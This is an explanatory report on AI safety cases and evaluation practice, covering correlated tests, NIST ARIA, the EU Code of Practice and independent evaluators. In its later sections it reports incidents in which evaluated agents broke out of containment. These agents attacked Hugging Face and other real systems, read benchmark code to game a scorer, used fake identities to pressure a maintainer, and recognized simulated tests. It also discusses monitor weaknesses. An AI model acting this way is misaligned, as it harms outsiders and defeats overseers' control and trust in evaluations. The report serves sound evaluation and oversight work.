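Safety cases usually cite several tests, but a second test can add much less evidence than it seems to if the same problem could make both tests miss a danger. Suppose that an acceptable model always passes two tests and an unsafe model passes each of them 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model passes both only 1% of the time. Someone who started with even odds that a model was unsafe would put the probability at about 1% after it passed both tests.

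Now suppose that 8% of unsafe models recognize both tests and behave well throughout. The other 92% pass each test about 2.2% of the time, so an unsafe model still passes any single test 10% of the time. But the probability of passing both is:

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 0.08

| Tests passed | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| One | 9.1% |
| Two independent tests | 1.0% |
| Two tests that the same models recognize | 7.4% |
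| A hundred tests that the same models recognize | 7.4% |
| Two tests that the same models recognize, plus one independent test | 0.8% |

A third test with a different weakness would be far more useful here than another 98 of the same kind. Kaur uses information theory to argue more generally that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the tests together can reveal no more about its safety than that strategy does.

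Tests can share weaknesses other than evaluation awareness. Two benchmarks may use the same model judge, and a capability test and an uplift trial may both use a model that refuses dangerous questions. Developers can look for such links by asking, for each test they cite, what would make it wrong and whether the same fault would affect the others. The size of the overlap is usually unknown, so the calculation above is more useful as a warning than as a source of exact probabilities.

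### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA program tests every product in the same three ways. Under the *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (NIST, 2024), model testing confirms claimed capabilities, red teaming stresses the application, and field testing examines how people use it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals, or plan trips.

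These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. Extracting spoilers, for example, stood in for extracting private or dangerous information. This makes testing safe and cheap, but an application that withholds the ending of a television series may not protect medical records equally well.

NIST (2025) reports that annotators reviewed 508 conversations and recorded a guardrail violation in 185 of the 630 ratings that gave a yes or no answer (29%). In a smaller set of calibrated ratings, the share was 49 of 267 (18%). Neither figure estimates the failure rate in ordinary use, because some testers were trying to cause violations. NIST also counts withholding permitted information as a violation, so the figures combine leaks with excessive caution.

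NIST combines the results in a measurement tree. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a structure with the data at the bottom and a summary at each higher level. Each summary can be an average, a maximum or something else. Readers can trace the overall score back to the ratings that produced it, which they can't do with a single number on a leaderboard.

NIST gives three examples, scored from 0 to 10, with higher scores indicating more risk:

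| Test | Trip planner | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In each example, the overall score equals the worst of the three results, and the worst result came from a different kind of test each time. Judged by the model tests alone, the trip planner would have seemed almost free of problems. Taking the worst result also prevents a good score on one test from hiding a bad score on another. Averaging would lower the meal planner's score from 6.30 to 4.16. But the worst of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and the meal planner's model test had only eight prompts.

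The tree is also more informative than the overall score. Field testers rated the TV application's risk at 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but at 0 for revealing spoilers. A buyer worried about leaks could easily misread the overall score of 4.29.

NIST warns against comparing the three examples because each involves a different application and task. Greenberg and colleagues consider measurement trees better for describing one system than for ranking several, at least until the trees can account for uncertainty. ARIA doesn't set an acceptable score, and GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that it is not a certification program. A hospital could use ARIA to organize the evidence, but would still have to write the safety case.

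### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's approach starts with the risk and lets developers choose the tests. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and its chairs expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

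The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text. It lists examples of evaluation methods, including "Q&A sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming" and other adversarial testing, along with "human uplift studies, model organisms, simulations" and stand-ins for tests that would involve classified material. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw, like the one that signaled when it recognized a test. Developers must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behavior.

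The standards are demanding but leave a lot to judgment:

| Subject | Wording of the Code | What the developer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of method | "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk" | Which method can support which claim |
| Quality | "high scientific and technical rigour" | How much statistical uncertainty is acceptable |
| Elicitation | "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" | How skilled and well funded those actors are |
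| Time | "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" | Which risks need longer |
| Safety margin | "appropriate for the systemic risk" | How large the margin should be |

The Code defines rigor as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means a result should reflect what the evaluators meant to test, hold outside the test, and come out the same when someone repeats the test. By this standard, a benchmark score with no evidence about real use would be incomplete, even if it was very precise.

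The Code also requires something close to a safety case. Developers must define measurable risk tiers, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They must update their report if one of those conditions occurs, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

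The AI Office, which oversees these models within the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Mätzler was still drawing lessons from these first requests in December 2026, so it is too early to know how strictly the office will interpret words such as "appropriate".

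### Capability thresholds

Developers' frameworks link evaluations to decisions through capability thresholds. A company defines a dangerous level of ability in advance and specifies the safeguards a model must have once it reaches that level. Capability tests help show whether the model has crossed the threshold, and red teaming helps show whether the safeguards work.

When evidence about capability is weak, a developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability can assume the model has it and apply the safeguards anyway. However, a developer may decide that a model has not crossed a threshold despite some doubt, as Anthropic did in June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under a strict threshold rule, an uncertain finding that a model is below the threshold leads to the same safeguards as a confident one, so the decision depends heavily on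 where the burden of proof lies.

The laboratory trial with novices shows how much the burden of proof can matter. If a framework required stronger safeguards for any model that doubled novices' success rate, the trial's result would be ambiguous, because its pooled estimate was below a doubling but its interval included one. A developer that relied on the best estimate would not add safeguards, but one that had to rule out a doubling would. The Code's safety margin favors the second rule because developers must allow for weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, though they still choose the size of the margin.

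The three approaches differ in who chooses the tests and what follows from the results:

| | Who chooses the tests | How the results are combined | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | NIST, with the same three levels for every application | A measurement tree | A description of the application |
| EU Code | The developer, for each systemic risk | A written justification with a safety margin | Release, restriction or withdrawal |
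| Developers' frameworks | The developer, for each threshold | A judgment about whether the model has crossed it | The safeguards that the model needs |

None of them would be enough for the hospital. ARIA sets no limit on risk, and the Code and the developers' thresholds mainly concern large-scale dangers. A model could be well below every weapons threshold and still make too many medication errors.

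### Outside checks

Outside evaluators can test a model and challenge the developer's interpretation of the results. Their independence depends on what they are allowed to see and publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their findings. The company also wrote its own summary of the main results.

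The Code has stricter rules on independent evaluation after release. Developers must give some independent evaluators free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and generally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Before release, developers must also have outsiders evaluate each systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. If they search properly and can't find qualified evaluators, they may go ahead but must take the extra uncertainty into account. That exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it means the riskiest and least understood subjects may get the least outside scrutiny.

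In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Unlike someone who receives only a finished model, embedded evaluators could see which tests a company ran but left out of its report. They would also depend on the company for daily access, so it matters a great deal whether they can publish without its approval. The next section considers the drawbacks of wider access.

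A public authority can go further because it can act on what it finds. Weidinger and colleagues point to US car safety, where a 1966 law led to a federal testing agency. The agency's monitoring contributed to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tires by the early 1980s. The AI Office has comparable legal powers, but it needs enough specialists to use them. When the Code came out in 2025, the chairs of its safety chapter supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

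Public bodies can also leave evidence out. In October 2024, around 40 researchers took part in a two-day ARIA red-teaming exercise and found 139 new ways to break AI systems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that the results had not been published, reportedly for political reasons. Requiring companies and governments to publish every evaluation, whatever it finds, would help, though some details of dangerous capabilities would have to stay secret.

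### Who writes the argument

Critics of safety cases object that the developer chooses the evidence and writes the argument. A company that wants to release a model has a strong reason to look for supporting evidence and stop once it has enough. The structure of the case doesn't prevent this, and a well-written argument may persuade regulators more than the evidence justifies.

Choosing which test results to report can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing each of ten independent tests. If the developer names three tests in advance, the model will pass all three only 2.7% of the time. If the developer instead runs all ten and cites any three that the model passed, it will have enough passes 62% of the time, and its safety case could look identical to one based on tests named in advance.

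Kaur recommends that developers register the harms, target failure rates and decision criteria before testing, which would make it much harder to choose favorable tests afterwards. The Code asks for all relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but the developer still decides what is relevant. The Code also suggests that the executive who oversees risk assessment should not be responsible for building the products.

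Published reports often lack the details that outsiders need to check an argument. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents explained how far the trials depended on one another. Readers therefore couldn't repeat even the simple calculations in this section.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, told reporters that companies should not release systems they themselves call very dangerous, according to cash.ch. This principle is sensible, but it could encourage companies to be less open about their doubts. Regulators can reduce this incentive by asking every company the same specific questions and penalizing those that leave out what they knew.

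The objection is a good reason not to let developers approve their own safety cases, but a weaker reason to abandon safety cases. A developer that publishes only scores also chooses its evidence, and it doesn't explain why it considers the model safe. In the hospital example, a critic could accept the pharmacists' results but challenge the assumption about planted errors and propose an experiment to test it. Such criticism can affect the decision only if the critic has access to the evidence and someone other than the developer can block deployment.

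## Trade-offs in designing and running evaluations

The hospital in the previous section tested its tool on its own patients' records, so the results apply well to its wards. They would be much less useful to another hospital that wanted to compare several suppliers. Evaluators often find that improving a test in one respect makes it worse in another.

### Comparability and context

In a shared test, every system gets the same items and the same scoring rule, which makes ranking easy. A tailored test uses the tasks and people of one setting. The two can favor different products, as these invented figures show:

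| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on general questions | 1% | 2% |
| Failure rate on medication questions | 4% | 1% |
| Shared test (80% general, 20% medication) | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Hospital's own use (20% general, 80% medication) | 3.4% | 1.2% |

Product A scores slightly better than product B on the shared test but would fail almost three times as often at the hospital. If the test's publisher reports scores for each category separately, the hospital can apply its own weights instead of paying for a new test. This works only if the test's medication questions resemble the ones the hospital's staff ask.

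Results from human trials are harder to reweight. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, participants, task and setting, and asks researchers to state where else they expect the result to hold. Repeating the trial would test that expectation, but outsiders can't keep a copy of most commercial models, so they can't repeat it with the same model once the developer withdraws that model. They have to rely on saved prompts, logs and version details, which help readers interpret the old result.

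Weidinger and colleagues suggest using experience from real settings to improve shared benchmarks. For example, monitoring might show that users often misunderstand code written by a model even though the code works. Developers could then add a readability test to the benchmark. The new version would be more relevant, but its scores would not be comparable with the old ones. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running both versions on the same few systems for a while.

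### Openness and protection

Outsiders can find mistakes in a test only if they can read it. Blodgett and colleagues could object to a stereotyping test's use of the harmless pair "Norwegian" and "salmon" because the test was public. But developers can also train models on public test items, and items about dangerous subjects may help people do harm.

Agents may also look up a test while taking it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this happened in July 2026 with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden text. Some agents got onto the internet without permission and read the benchmark's paper and public code, which made the correct answers easy to work out. The paper also described a check that the agent had used the intended method. OpenAI's own scoring software had no such check, but the agents didn't know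 this, and many went on attacking outside systems for days after they had the right answer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

One remedy is to keep part of the test private, as MLCommons does with half of its AILuminate prompts. If the publisher divides the items at random, the gap between a model's public and private scores indicates how much training on the public items has raised its score. Suppose a model passes 99% of 500 public items and 97% of 500 private ones. The gap is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 3.7, so training on the public items has probably raised the score, but perhaps only slightly.

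Private test items can contain errors that no outsider will notice, and they can leak. OpenAI reports that some of its agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Evaluators also reveal their items whenever they send them to a model on its developer's servers. Evaluators can ask the developer not to keep the items, and can replace some of them each year. Publishing the retired items would let outsiders check how good the test was, though only after people had relied on it.

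Organizations can also disclose part of their results. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report. The public still can't check those passages, but someone outside the company has read them. In a later investigation of its models' attacks on real systems, Anthropic (2026) published the full transcript of the case that worried it most. Other researchers can analyze that case, but one transcript can't show how typical the behavior was.

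### Realism and containment

To find out how much damage an attacker could do with a model, evaluators switch off its safeguards and give it the tools an attacker would have. If the model then reaches real systems, those conditions make it more dangerous. In the summer of 2026, three organizations disclosed that this had happened during their cybersecurity evaluations:

| | Intended internet access | How agents reached real systems | How the organization found out |
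|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None, apart from an internal service for downloading software | They exploited security flaws in that service | A security alert on July 19 |
| Anthropic | None | An outside partner had left access open by mistake | A review of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI | Open | They used the access AISI had given them | A security alert on July 28 |

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident made up 22% of all 898 tasks, but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another during it.

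OpenAI ran the model without safeguards in this evaluation, which is realistic for an attacker who stole the model but not for ordinary customers, who can't run it that way. When OpenAI later tested the same kind of task with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, it found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and later found a fourth, from January. In each case, the model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target.

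AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

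Nine of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5, which is 21% of the 43 runs with that model. This percentage is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

Anthropic responded by halting external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and it briefly paused its internal ones too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already paused some of its own work. By the end of August, Anthropic had restarted both kinds of evaluation under new rules, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out:

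- Evaluations run without internet access by default, and evaluators verify this each time.
- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape from the test environment under close supervision.
- Evaluators confirm that the task has a solution.
- Prompts state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no access.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes out of bounds.

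Prompt wording matters because a claim in the prompt can turn out to be false. Anthropic thinks that a model may have doubted that anything it saw was real because it had been told it was offline and then found it was online.

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during all evaluations in which they use tools. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

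Containment also makes some results less informative. An agent may fail only because it can't download a common tool, which makes the test less reliable as an upper bound on what the agent can do. AISI's finer controls could help by allowing approved downloads and blocking everything else. A monitor that stops a run early prevents harm, but evaluators then can't see what the agent would have done next.

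Stating the limits in the prompt has a similar drawback. In AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, adding one sentence about what was out of scope prevented most of the supply-chain attacks. A test with that sentence is safer, but it can't show what the model does for a user who forgets to include it. Evaluators can study that separately in a full simulation, where the model's actions have no real effects.

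Results from a simulation may not carry over to the real world if the model recognizes that it is in one. Anthropic recreated elements of its incidents and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

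For cyberattacks, evaluators should usually choose a contained test, even though it is less realistic. If the result is unclear, they can repeat the test with more tools, but they can't undo an attack on an outsider.

### Speed, cost and depth

Even a fixed test can be expensive. In 2022, researchers ran the benchmark collection HELM on 30 models. Weidinger and colleagues report that access to the commercial models cost $38,000, although Anthropic and Microsoft provided theirs for free. Running the open models took 20,000 hours of computing on A100s, a type of data-center chip. By contrast, researchers could run older language tests on a laptop within a few hours.

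Agent tests can use far more computing power per item:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Attempting each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks once, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 3.55 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $3,550. Ten attempts at each task would cost $35,500 for one model, almost as much as HELM's entire bill for commercial access.

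Using human participants can cost less than this or much more. The prizes in Gray Swan's 2026 red-teaming competition came to about 15 cents per attempt, or $4.60 per successful attack. At £2.25 each, payments to the 1,298 participants in the medical trial would come to about £2,900. Neither figure includes staff time, which is probably the larger cost. The laboratory trial with novices must have cost far more per person, since 153 people had access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks.

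Working quickly can also make findings less accurate, as Anthropic's review of its incidents shows. To disclose them quickly, the company used an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, which missed the set containing the fourth incident. It also said in July that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence to the contrary, and that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote.

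Waiting would also have had a downside, because other evaluators would have had less reason to check their own test environments. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early can lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

Working in stages is a partial remedy. In its second search, Anthropic screened about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This left 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review more closely, and it found no further incidents of similar severity. Screening makes a very large search practical, but Claude can't find incidents in transcripts that the screening has discarded.

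### Dividing a fixed budget

The best use of an evaluation budget depends on the goal. Suppose a company has $60,000 to evaluate a chatbot that advises patients on how urgently they need care. It might want to find serious failures before release, or to measure whether patients make better decisions with the chatbot than with their usual sources.

The prices in this example are invented. A benchmark costs $1 per prompt, including checks on the scoring. An expert red teamer costs $1,000 a day and has a 1 in 30 chance each day of finding a particular serious failure. A trial costs $10,000 to set up and $50 per participant. It compares two equal groups, one with the chatbot and one without, and about half the people without it make the right decision.

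| | Plan for finding failures | Plan for measuring the effect | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $3,000 (3,000 prompts) | $3,000 (3,000 prompts) | $20,000 (20,000 prompts) |
| Red team | $45,000 (45 days) | $5,000 (5 days) | $20,000 (20 days) |
| Trial | $12,000 (40 people) | $52,000 (840 people) | $20,000 (200 people) |
| Chance of finding the failure | 78% | 16% | 49% |
| Smallest effect the trial has an 80% chance of detecting | 44 points | 10 points | 20 points |

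In the first plan, the trial is only a pilot, so it can't measure the chatbot's effect. But if 10% of users misunderstand the advice in some way, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 pilot users who use the chatbot will.

The five days of red teaming in the second plan are mainly meant to protect participants from obvious dangers. The equal split is worse for each goal than the plan suited to that goal. If no prompt produced a failure, its extra benchmark prompts would lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.015%, but only for questions like those in the benchmark.

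Prices can change the answer. If each participant cost $500, the second plan's budget would pay for only 84 people, and the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 31 points or more. The company might then do better to study a narrower question. Whatever the goal, it should run the benchmark first, because if the chatbot fails badly there, the company can save the other $57,000.

### Access and independence

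Outside evaluators depend on the company for information, and the company may limit what they see, how long they have and what they publish. For a 2025 review of a pilot risk report from Anthropic, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and credits them with allowing more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind. The terms of later projects still varied widely:

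| Project | What evaluators saw | Time and people | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Over 1,000 unredacted transcripts | Three people, six days on site | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring system | Internal code, documents and some staff | Two people, three weeks | Broad public summary only, with no separate disclosure of redactions |
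| Review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | The report alone | Three people, a fairly light review | Anthropic could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Six people | No veto over findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |

Deeper access can reveal problems that a written report would not. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own account. Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic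 discovered transcripts it had missed.

The scope a company sets can matter as much as the access it grants. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. By OpenAI's own account, one of its teams had noticed unauthorized internet access in late May. The outside investigators could describe the attack in detail, but they had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it. OpenAI was more flexible within the agreed scope. METR (2026) reports that the company supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August after the investigators pointed out gaps.

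A company's veto over publication can matter even if it never changes the text. Readers of the October review know that Anthropic redacted nothing, but they would never see a review that it had blocked. Announcing each review before it begins would at least let readers notice if one never appeared.

Companies have some good reasons for wanting control, because evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's compromise, which has three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval and publicly challenge redactions. METR is in the highest tier, but even its team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Customer data matters little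 to the evaluation, but the architecture could be relevant to some risks.

Evaluators can also depend financially on the companies they evaluate. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, although METR's *Featured Research* says that AI companies have given it access and tokens. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

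Refusing payment avoids that conflict, but only organizations with other funding can afford it. The company also still chooses the evaluator, and could decline to invite a critic back. An independent body that chose the evaluators and paid them from a common fund would reduce both problems, if companies had to admit the evaluators it sent.
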